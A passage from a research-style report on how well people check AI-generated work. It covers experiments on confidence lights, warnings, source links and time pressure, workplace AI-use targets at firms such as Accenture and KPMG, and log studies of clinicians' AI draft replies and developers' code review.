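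The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind them that it makes mistakes. It also showed a confidence rating for the particular case, as a number and a coloured light. The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the procedure.

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
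2. The system takes the mean of the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be barely noticeable or quite large. They saw the coloured light and the accuracy figure together, so the trial can't show whether the light would have worked without the figure. The overall score also combines cases with sound and flawed advice. The nudge could make physicians better at rejecting bad advice but slightly worse at accepting good advice, and still raise the average.

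The 2025 and 2026 trials are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the nudge recovers about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier one. The 2025 comparison group received unmodified advice, while both groups in 2026 received the same flawed advice. The model had also changed.

A more serious concern is whether the light would catch errors that a model makes by itself. The researchers wrote the errors in the trial, and other models may easily detect a flaw inserted into an otherwise sensible recommendation. If several models have learned the same false claim, they may all express confidence in it and produce an orange or even a green light. In Ahuja's tests on long financial filings, models' stated confidence separated right from wrong statements barely better than chance. The lights beside the analyst's 40 claims could suggest which sources to open first, but they are a poor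 substitute for checking the annual report.

### Warnings, links, explanations and forced judgement

A general warning is the easiest intervention for an organisation to adopt, but the evidence that it works is among the weakest. Blanchard and colleagues review a randomised trial in which showing medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they took diagnostic advice, compared with showing no notice. In another study, an intervention that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

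A warning can also make people rely less on correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a reader accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, and after seeing a disclaimer accepts 70% of each. She accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more correct ones, and she is no better at telling them apart. Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), also described by Blanchard and colleagues, in which 400 participants worked on law school admission problems and numerical estimates. A persistent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and a format that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, participants became more confident after making poor choices.

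The evidence for links to sources is stronger. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. They then ran an experiment in which 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI model whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included clickable sources.

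Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a link makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

That account also suggests that links won't help when they save the analyst very little effort, as when the linked report is paywalled. People may take the presence of a link as a sign of quality. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely clicked the links.

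Explanations sometimes expose an error. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictions, and participants relied less on those answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in an experiment with mazes, concluded that explanations can reduce overreliance. The findings need not conflict, because anyone can trace a proposed route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, while someone reading a fluent paragraph about an unfamiliar market has no comparable way to check it. If newer models' explanations contain fewer contradictions, readers will have fewer such clues to errors.

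Another design, evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. In the study of illegal online content, when the AI was wrong, users chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with this design than with conventional explanations. This large effect came from a task with a defined set of legal provisions, whereas a market briefing has no such list of alternatives for each of its claims.

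Showing reviewers more than one answer may not be enough to help them correct errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind an organisation might pass to a human reviewer. The model was wrong on 76 of them. When participants saw its two leading answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time, so reviewers may correctly doubt the model on hard questions without knowing the right answer themselves.

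Telling people where a model tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that in Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), descriptions of an AI system's behaviour improved participants' error detection and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task. A consultancy could replace "AI can make mistakes" with "this tool often takes the figure from the previous year's column". Someone would have to discover that pattern first and revise the notice when the tool changed. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that even experts may struggle to identify where AI performs poorly, so their intuition may not be enough.

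An older approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called such interface steps cognitive forcing functions and found that they could reduce overreliance in decisions about nutrition. In one version, users give their own answer before they see the AI's. But these steps can make people rely less on AI in general without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

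In *EduPanel*, experts who had already made their own ratings revised only 21% of them when the AI's output contained a planted error. *EduPanel* classes 17% of those revisions as misdirection, or about 11 of 312 ratings. But the experts revised an even smaller share (17%) when the AI was right. Having a prior view may have protected them from the AI's mistakes, but it also meant they made little use of its help.

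Forced judgement would suit some parts of the analyst's work better than others. She could write down her own view of a competitor's prospects before reading the draft. Guessing 40 market shares in advance would be pointless, because she has no basis for the guesses and can look up the answers.

### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested people who worked with an automated aid in a simulated task. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes a related argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues appear to make people less likely to seek other diagnostic information. Accountability would presumably give them a reason to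 look for that information.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to language models. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' main table manipulates whether participants must answer for their mistakes. In the earlier cost model, accountability raises *s*, the share of an error's cost that the analyst bears. This should make her open more sources, but it would not help her recognise a subtle error once she had opened them.

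How well people check also depends on what they are held accountable for. If a firm tells staff they are responsible for quality but reviews only their delivery dates, it is holding them accountable for speed. A firm could test whether accountability for checking helps by telling half of its reviewers in advance that they will have to explain their checks on three randomly chosen claims, then comparing how many planted errors each half finds.

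### Why reviewers miss more of the errors when errors are rare

As models improve, reviewers will have fewer errors to find, and research on searching and classifying suggests that they may also catch a smaller share of those errors. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 57 university students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. Students shown blocks in which only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When the proportion was higher, students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. They knew the proportion before each block began and had already practised with feedback, so surprise can't explain the result.

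Part of this shift is sensible. If only one cell in ten is cancerous, someone who wants to be right as often as possible does best to call an ambiguous image "not cancerous". The shift becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does with cancer and often does with a client's figures.

The rates from *EduPanel* show how rare errors could discourage a conscientious reviewer. Its experts caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. Roughly a quarter of the outputs were wrong, so about 59% of the experts' objections were justified. If only 2% of outputs had been wrong and the experts had behaved the same way, about 8% of their objections would have been justified. A reviewer who looks up a dozen suspicious claims and finds that 11 are fine may reasonably become less suspicious.

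Asking more people does not always help. Epping and colleagues combined seven judgements of each image by majority vote. This usually reduced errors, but at 10% prevalence the majority missed more cancerous cells than individuals did. If three people each independently catch 90% of errors, a majority vote catches 97.2%. If they each catch 48.9%, the vote catches only 48.4%, because voting tends to confirm the mistake when most people are wrong.

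An office can avoid this by holding a document if any reader objects. Two independent readers who each catch 48.9% of errors would catch about 74% between them, though they would also raise more false alarms. The gain in practice would probably be smaller, because both readers expect the draft to be fine for the same reason.

Naito uses the effect to answer the objection that better models will make supervision easier, arguing that the cost of verifying highly accurate output could rise. Clients would not necessarily receive more errors, because in the earlier cost example an unchecked draft from the better model was as accurate as a fully checked draft from the old one. But if reviewers miss nearly every error, the firm spends two hours on a check that achieves almost nothing.

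Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Participants labelled a mix of images with known answers, on which they got feedback, and images without known answers. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images without known answers, and the researchers varied their share of the feedback images. Participants missed fewer rare cases when that share was 50% instead of 20%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped too, especially after the researchers corrected statistically for participants' tendency to give low estimates.

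A firm could borrow this by regularly giving reviewers practice drafts in which half the claims are wrong, then telling them the answers. Because these drafts would be separate from client work, nobody would have to remove the planted errors before delivery. But people judge a blood cell by eye, whereas the analyst can check a claim by opening its source. The rarity of errors probably has its greatest effect on whether she opens the source at all.

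### How far the results carry to work

The experiments used error rates that would get most office tools withdrawn.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | AI-drafted replies to patients | 22% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Suggestions from an invented AI product | 30%, after ten correct ones |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 22 physicians in the group with errors | ChatGPT-4o recommendations | 50% |
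| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 | 72 physicians | ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations | 50% |
| *EduPanel* | Experts | AI ratings of teaching videos | About 25% |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Study participants | Answers in which the model had low confidence | 62% |

Researchers need a high error rate in their test material because they have few participants and little time. If 2% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study had been wrong, each physician would have needed to read about 200 to see four errors. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), so reviewers at work may well miss a larger share than reviewers in these studies.

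Review can also be very effective when error rates are high. *For the record* reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who find mistakes in most drafts have good reason to keep looking. However, this is one result from a different technology, and live clinical use needs its own evidence.

Simulated stakes can make participants more or less careful than usual, but clinicians don't always check carefully with real patients. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10% of cases. A quarter is well below the two thirds in Biro and colleagues' study, but the tools and tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the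 stakes.

The experiments also impose artificial time limits. In their first trial, Qazi and colleagues gave physicians 75 minutes for six cases, an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and did not vary the limit.

The use of older models is a limited problem because the results depend mostly on how people respond to plausible advice, which changes more slowly than software. In several of these experiments the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did not use a real AI system. The types of error tested may become outdated quickly, however. A misspelt medicine is probably not typical of a current model's mistakes, though a model of any generation could overlook a dangerous diagnosis. If newer models make fewer glaring mistakes and a larger share of their errors are almost right, the experiments may overstate how many errors reviewers will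 catch.

Experiments with planted errors also measure only what happens when the AI is wrong, so they can't show whether people do better or worse with it overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Wrong prompts may have misled some radiologists, as in the laboratory, but the AI helped detection more than it harmed it.

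In a trial of fifty physicians working on harder diagnostic cases, access to GPT-4 made no measurable difference. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain why the two trials had different results. A radiologist can inspect a flagged spot on a mammogram quickly, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Neither trial tested this explanation, but it matches the difference between looking up the analyst's market shares and judging a competitor's prospects.

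## How time pressure changes checking

Deadlines, queues and targets can each leave the analyst short of time for checking. If her client wants a briefing at six, she can check it only in the time left after drafting. In a queue, no single briefing need be urgent, but every minute she spends on one delays the next. A target for output or AI use may set no time limit, but it leads her managers to count finished briefings or log-ins, and opening 40 sources adds to neither count.

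These pressures also need different remedies. An extra hour helps an employee facing a deadline but does little for one working through a queue, because the next briefing is already waiting. If an employee's promotion depends on how often she uses AI, an extra hour gives her no new reason to check its output.

### One essay, in 10 minutes or 30

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment on how a deadline changes the value of a chatbot. The 393 participants, all in the United States, played city council members deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the local water. The company would deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay justifying their decision.

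In a pilot with no time limit, people took about 20 minutes on average. The researchers gave roughly half of the participants 10 minutes and the rest 30. They also randomly varied when participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot loaded with all seven documents. Some had it throughout, some for the first third of the time, some for the last third and some never.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each explicit judgement of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, repeated argument or writing error. The recall score reflects how many of the seven documents participants could later summarise from memory.

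| Chatbot access | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who started alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse essays when they had 30. This overall pattern is unlikely to be chance (p < .001 for the interaction between access and time), but the differences between individual groups are less certain. At 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access wrote significantly better essays than people with late access, but not significantly better than people with no chatbot. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly, so starting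 with the chatbot may not have made the essays worse.

The groups differed more clearly in how much they gained from extra time. The reported standard errors imply that essay scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Twenty more minutes therefore raised scores by at least one standard deviation for people who started alone, and by less than half a standard deviation for people who started with the chatbot.

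This experiment measured reasoning and recall rather than verification. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot never misrepresented a document, so participants probably lost little by trusting it. The closest measure of source-checking is a log of which documents people opened, since they could not compare a claim with a document they left closed while writing. With 30 minutes, participants who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for those without it. They also judged the documents' trustworthiness correctly less often (34% against 44%).

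Among participants with 30 minutes and continuous access to the chatbot, 37.8% said they used it to confirm facts or resolve uncertainties. Its answers linked to the documents, so participants could actually verify them if they followed the links. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely varied between the groups, which is another reason to doubt what staff report about the quality of their work under pressure.

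### When a deadline makes the pieces bigger

Rushing can also leave a person with more to check at once. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four people from different teams racing to build software at a 28-hour hackathon in central Europe in September 2025.

One interviewee, a computer science student, normally asked AI for small pieces of code that were easy to review and fit into the rest of the program. At the hackathon, the student "had to let it write a bigger chunk of code", and later worried about being unable to explain every detail. This is only one person's account, but checking could plausibly get worse this way without anyone deciding to skip it.

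None of the four teams had rules on AI, yet all four interviewees described checking or editing its output. A software engineer whose team could not have finished without AI still described checking generated code line by line. Another engineer often couldn't tell whether the tool's data science was right, because the mathematics was unfamiliar. More time would have helped only if it was enough to learn the subject or find someone who knew it.

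The judges also scored teams on how skilfully they used AI, so the event rewarded using the tools as well as finishing on time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that organisers could also score whether participants can explain what they submit, but did not test this idea.

### Many small decisions against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that more closely resembles working through a queue. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many fictional aliens as they could, choosing a medicine for each by applying rules to its symptoms. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The rules were always on the screen, so participants could check any recommendation against them.

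Some of the 316 participants saw two countdown timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting a limit of 60 seconds per alien. The others saw no timer. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, the timers raised overreliance (giving the same answer as the AI when its answer was wrong or inferior) from 41% to 59% (p = .008). The timers also cut the time these participants spent on each alien from 76 seconds to 41.

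Under time pressure, the accuracy score of people using AI fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, while the score of people without it fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI kept hurried people's average up even as they accepted more of its mistakes. A firm that tracks only average quality could therefore conclude that its busiest staff are coping well.

People may also keep hurrying after time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had 159 people alternate between timed and untimed five-minute sessions, and found no significant rise in overreliance when the timers were on. But participants who had worked with a timer kept working fast without one, so their later untimed sessions did not show how they would behave unhurried. Staff might likewise not return to careful checking on their own after a busy season, though a short session of puzzles is weak evidence about working habits.

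Time pressure doesn't always make people rely on AI more. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) studied people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, having less time for the first answer did not consistently increase people's reliance on the AI, and having less time to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer usually reduced it.

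These findings fit together if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they have first. Psychologists call this anchoring. People adjust from an initial piece of information, and they may stop sooner when time is short. An analyst who starts from an AI draft could keep too much of it, while one who starts from her own view could reject a correction she should have accepted.

Two other experiments provide weaker or more mixed evidence. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI-assisted pathology, alignment with the AI's advice averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison is only descriptive, and some of the extra agreement may have been with good advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure made people use AI advice less appropriately and reduced their accuracy.

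The second of these experiments also put some participants at risk of losing money. They spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but did somewhat worse overall. A firm that raises the penalty for errors may likewise get slower work without better checks.

These experiments, like most on AI advice, measure reliance rather than checking, so they can't show whether hurried people check badly or don't check at all.

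### Targets for using AI

Some large employers now track how often staff use AI. In February 2026, the consulting firm Accenture began collecting data on some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. It told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption", according to *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a Financial Times report syndicated in The Irish Times. One person who knew about the change but was not directly affected said they would quit immediately if it applied to them.

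KPMG's US advisory division has a dashboard that lets staff compare their AI use with their colleagues'. The division has about 10,000 employees and wants them to use AI on roughly three quarters of working days, according to People Matters. The dashboard also tracks productivity gains, McCann (2026) reports in *KPMG Introduces Employee AI Tracking to Move From Adoption to Productivity*. Other companies rely less on numbers. Amazon's home-security business Ring requires every application for promotion to explain how the employee uses AI, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*.

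These reports do not measure checking, so they can't show whether the targets reduce it. There are reasons to expect some harm, though. The targets give no credit for checking, and they discourage employees from avoiding errors by doing a task without AI when checking the output would take longer than doing the work. An employee who is two days short of her target has a reason to use the tool for those tasks.

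The effect of a usage target on checking depends on how staff meet it. Some KPMG employees worried that the tracking was inaccurate and the figures easy to inflate, according to Outlook Business. An employee who types a trivial question each morning makes the usage data less accurate but puts no unchecked text in front of a client. Someone who meets the target honestly, by drafting more client work with AI, creates more to check. A target that appears more successful could therefore be riskier, unless the firm also provides time for review.

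More sophisticated measures of AI use can also miss whether staff check sources. Deccan Herald's *AI in Business* describes a study by KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin of 1.4 million workplace interactions with AI. Sophisticated use correlated with four signals: returning to AI often, refining its output persistently, making ambitious requests and choosing tools deliberately. None of these requires opening a source. An employee could spend an hour improving a briefing's wording with the chatbot and still leave a wrong market share figure in it.

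Tim Walsh, KPMG's US chief executive, has stressed that people need to check the results of AI agents because agents can make mistakes, according to InfoCom's *Οι AI agents αποδίδουν, αλλά λίγοι Αμερικανοί CEOs βλέπουν ριζικές αλλαγές* (2026). But an employee deciding how to spend her last half hour may pay more attention to a number on her dashboard than to a general statement from the chief executive.

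Accenture's policy exempts staff in 12 European countries, so the firm could test the policy's effect by comparing how often exempt and non-exempt managers caught planted errors before and after it began. Countries differ in many other ways, but a change only among non-exempt managers would be good evidence that the policy had an effect.

Employers may be losing enthusiasm for incentives to use AI more. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) attributes the change to rising costs. A firm that cuts AI use to save money might also have fewer outputs to check, but reviewers could remain just as rushed if it cuts their hours too.

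### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, timed participants copied 44% of the AI's wrong or inferior answers if they had to answer first, compared with 59% if they saw the recommendation at once. Answering first took 55 seconds per alien instead of 41, and accuracy was similar. Without the timers, the two methods took about the same time. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the same two methods for reading X-rays and, according to Swaroop and colleagues, found no difference in the time spent.

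Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation seems most useful for people who habitually copy the AI. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, those participants scored 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they answered first. Other participants gained little from answering first.

Starting without the chatbot can backfire when the deadline is very tight. When Zhi and colleagues gave people 10 minutes to write an essay, those who got the chatbot late wrote the weakest essays, and 38% of them said they made little or no use of it. With 30 minutes, people who got it late wrote essays that were as good as those written without the chatbot, and less one-sided. The analyst should write down her own view of a competitor's prospects first if she has the afternoon. If she has only an hour, she may do better to start from the model's draft and spend the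 remaining time checking the riskiest claims.

The evidence for setting aside time for checking is less direct. Rastogi and colleagues (2022, cited by Swaroop and colleagues) found that giving people more time on a task reduced anchoring. Zhi and colleagues also tested more time, but did not reserve any of it for checking. In the 30-minute version, people with early access lost access to the chatbot after 10 minutes and had 20 minutes to work alone with the documents. They scored only 0.71 points higher than people with early access who had 10 minutes in total.

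Giving an analyst an hour to review an AI draft, with no set task, may achieve little because the analyst can spend it polishing the text. The firm would do better to assign a specific task for that hour, such as finding the source page for each of the ten riskiest figures. It could test this by planting errors in drafts and comparing reviewers who get only the hour with reviewers who also get a list of figures to trace.

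The evidence for working in smaller units comes mainly from the student at the hackathon, whose experience also shows that people may abandon small units just when they are most useful. Zhou and colleagues did not compare large and small pieces of code. Small units still have a practical advantage. If the analyst drafts and checks the briefing in four parts of ten claims each and runs out of time after the third, she knows which ten claims nobody has checked and can remove them or mark them as provisional.

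Small units work less well if each one needs separate approval, as under the German software company's rule of two emails per snippet. It would be better for the author to check each part as she goes and for a second person to review the whole.

A right to delay release is the least tested of the four countermeasures in these studies. Participants in Zhi and colleagues' experiment could not ask for more time, because the screen moved on automatically when time ran out. At the hackathon, a team that missed the deadline would have had nothing to show the judges.

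Such a right would probably help most where a delay would do little harm but an error would do a lot. A client may accept a briefing at nine the next morning, whereas a lawyer may need a court's permission to file late. The analyst must also be able to use the right without harming her career. If her manager approves every delay but mentions them all in her appraisal, she will soon stop asking. The firm could make asking easier by setting a rule in advance, for example that no briefing goes out with an unchecked figure in its summary.

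A briefing held back today takes up checking time tomorrow, so delaying briefings does not clear the backlog. If the analyst has to delay one every week, the firm is selling more briefings than it can check.

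## What logs and work records show about review in practice

Most office software records how people use it. A hospital's record system logs when a doctor opens a patient's message, and a code repository stores every comment that one developer leaves on another's work. These logs don't depend on what staff remember or admit. They record clicks, timings and changed text, but may not show whether anyone checked a model's output.

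An edit history with no changes doesn't show whether anyone checked the output. An analyst might have opened all 40 sources cited in a briefing, found every claim correct and sent the tool's draft unchanged, or might have sent it without reading it.

| Trace | What it measures | How careful checking can look careless | How careless work can look careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How much text differs between the draft and the final version | The reviewer confirms every claim and has nothing to change | The reviewer rewrites the tone and opens no source |
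| Dwell time | How long a document stays open, or the time between two clicks | The reviewer knows the subject or checks a paper copy | The draft stays on screen during lunch |
| Approval rate | The share of proposals that a person accepts | Nearly all the proposals are sound | The reviewer rejects some for matters of taste and misses the errors |
| Revert rate | How often people undo changes after release | A correct change becomes unnecessary when plans change | Nobody has noticed the defect |

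Traces are more informative when combined. If an analyst's browser history shows that they opened 40 reports, an unchanged draft is much more likely to mean that they checked it and found nothing to correct.

### Draft replies in clinicians' inboxes

Several large American health systems use generative AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through online portals. A clinician can edit the draft or start with a blank reply.

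*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses audit logs for 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City, from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model.

The tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. The 19.4% rate of draft use is probably a share of answered messages, because as a share of all messages it would mean that staff started almost every reply from a draft. On that reading, only about one in 26 drafts contributed to a reply, and the rest still added to what staff had to look through.

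A clinician may leave a draft unused because she spotted an error, disliked its length, or started typing without looking at it. An unused draft therefore doesn't show that she found an error. Physicians in the study preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so some rejections were probably about style.

Staff answered messages 6.76% faster with the drafts, although they took slightly more steps in the inbox. Turnaround time includes the hours a message waits, so faster replies don't necessarily mean that staff spent less time working or checking.

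An earlier study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), came closer to measuring the work. It examined 10,679 replies by 122 physicians in San Diego in 2023. Of the 52 who volunteered to try the AI drafts, 25 were randomly assigned to get them immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. The other 70 physicians were a comparison group.

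Drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). They did not measurably change the time spent replying, and replies became 17.9% longer. The exact figures may be out of date because this was an early version of the technology. Reading time ran from opening a message to clicking to start a reply, and reply time ran from that click to sending, so any time a doctor spent checking a draft after clicking "Start with Draft" would have counted as reply time.

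In the group that got the drafts immediately, the median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. One draft in the study had 103 words, which would take most people about 25 seconds to read. The five-second increase suggests that many doctors skimmed or ignored the drafts before the click, though they could have read them properly afterwards.

By default, the system added a statement that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message, so the statement could go out even if the doctor had changed nothing. In one published example, the doctor had clearly reviewed the draft, because she kept its first sentence but replaced a suggestion to consider an X-ray with a request that the patient come in for an examination.

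*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found similarly low use in other live pilots. Clinicians used 12% of drafts in one pilot, 20% in another and 17.5% in a third. Use in the third pilot rose to 35.8% after nurses joined. Only 2.6% of drafts in that pilot went out with little or no editing.

Those edits don't show that clinicians were catching errors, since some doctors in the earlier planted-error trial edited faulty drafts but left the errors in. To use edits as evidence of checking, a hospital would need to separate corrections to doses, diagnoses and advice from changes to the greeting.

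### What the Dartmouth analysis measured

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used 146,000 portal conversations from a rural health system. They set aside 144,000 for training models and built their tests from the remaining 2,000. No clinician edited a draft in the study, and the health system did not use the models on live messages.

They estimated the editing burden as follows.

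1. A clinician writes a reply to a patient's message.
2. A language model drafts its own reply to the same message.
3. A second model, trained to act as a judge, matches the content of the two replies.
4. Anything only in the clinician's reply counts as an expected addition, and anything only in the draft counts as an expected deletion.

Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when the researchers told it what kinds of content clinicians usually include. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but clinicians would have kept only 20% of the draft text. From these two measures, Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that such drafts would reduce editing by about a quarter compared with writing from scratch. The estimate counts additions and deletions equally, although deleting a sentence usually takes less time than writing one.

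If clinicians had started from another clinician's reply instead of the model's draft, they would have edited only 24% less. Much of the difference between a draft and the final message may therefore come from clinicians' own preferences, so a large edit distance is weak evidence that the draft was wrong.

Some differences between AI drafts and clinicians' replies matter clinically. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman with persistent nausea who was taking medication for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Checking each sentence of such a draft would not reveal the missing question.

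### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% comes from

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reported that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. The study covered 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016, before today's AI scribes. The doctors decided what the notes should say, and the software only converted speech to text.

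The percentages refer to notes with at least one clinically significant error. Professional transcriptionists first edited the software's text, which reduced the number of such notes from 138 to 32 (14.7% of all notes). The doctors then reviewed and signed the notes, which reduced the number to 17.

The software's text contained 468 clinically significant errors, of which 41 remained after the transcriptionists' edits and 21 after the doctors' review. The transcriptionists therefore removed about nine tenths of the errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. The doctors had the harder job in one respect, because the transcriptionists had probably already fixed the more obvious errors. A clinic that replaces the transcriptionist with an AI scribe and keeps only the doctor's sign-off can't expect the same reduction in errors.

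In one case, a doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN" and neither reviewer restored it, so the signed note listed regular doses.

In the same study, the median time between the note's return to the doctor and the signature was 23 hours and 25 minutes, and the longest was over 146 days. These figures mostly measure how long notes sat in a queue, so they can be misleading as a measure of review time.

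Unlike dictation software, AI scribes select what goes in the note as well as transcribing speech. *For the record* cites a hallucination rate of 1.47% of note sentences and an omission rate of 3.45% of transcript sentences. If hallucinations were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. Evaluators judged that 44% of the hallucinated sentences could change a patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected.

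Few studies measure how much editing these notes need. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft. The review also found that studies with declared financial ties to the product reported time savings more consistently. It recommends logging errors that remain after the clinician has checked the note, which would be more useful than measuring time saved again.

### A company that doubled its output

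Code review leaves unusually detailed records. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, other people or programs comment on it, and someone either merges the change into the shared code or closes the request without merging it. If the change causes trouble later, a developer can revert it, which restores the earlier code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses work records to follow 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other changes at the company contributed to this increase, and the researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI itself is a 1.46-fold increase.

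| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

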